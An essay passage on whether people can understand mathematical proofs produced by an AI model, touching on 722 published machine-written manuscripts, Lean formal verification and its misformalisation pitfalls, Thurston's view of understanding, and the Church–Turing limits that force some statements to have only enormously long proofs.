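People recently got a chance to find out how well they can follow an AI's mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Genewein and colleagues also list a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Their list includes a proposed proof of a conjecture about quantum computers by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, and attempts to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that certain problems in NP take exponential time. If one of these attempts succeeded, some problems would be easier than most theorists think, but Turing's limit would not change.

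Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. A Lean proof removes nearly all doubt that the conclusion follows, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. If someone wrote out Goldbach's conjecture with a faulty definition that counted every odd number as prime, the statement would be easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof.

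Checking a proof doesn't require understanding it. A clerk could check a Lean proof by hand without knowing what any of the symbols meant, like the man in the Chinese room. Mathematicians who understand a proof can usually explain its main idea in a few sentences, say which assumptions matter, and use the method on another problem. The geometer William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians want this understanding from a proof. He thought the controversy over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

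Mathematicians will need a long time to apply this test to the new results. One person who spent two weeks on each of the 722 manuscripts would take about 28 years. Sharing the work would help, but the model could produce many more manuscripts in the meantime. People may therefore fall far behind an AI even if they could understand any one of its proofs.

If specialists come to understand the manuscripts, that will be some evidence for Aaronson's conjecture that humans could follow any AI at a slow enough speed, but not strong evidence, because models learn mathematics largely from human writing and express their results in human notation. A better test would be a correct proof whose main idea the specialists still didn't understand after years of study. Even that wouldn't refute the conjecture, since they might need more time.

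Turing's limit means that some provable statements have only proofs too long for anyone to read. If a computer could calculate, from a statement's length, the maximum length of its shortest proof, it could find out whether the statement has a proof by trying every string up to that length. Church and Turing showed that no method can do this for every statement, so no computer can calculate that maximum, and some short statements must have only enormously long proofs. An AI might be fast enough to find and check some proofs that no human could finish reading, but if those were the shortest proofs, it couldn't give us shorter ones without adding new axioms.

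A proof like this wouldn't have to come from a superior mind, since Appel and Haken's program helped prove the four-colour theorem without any insight into maps.
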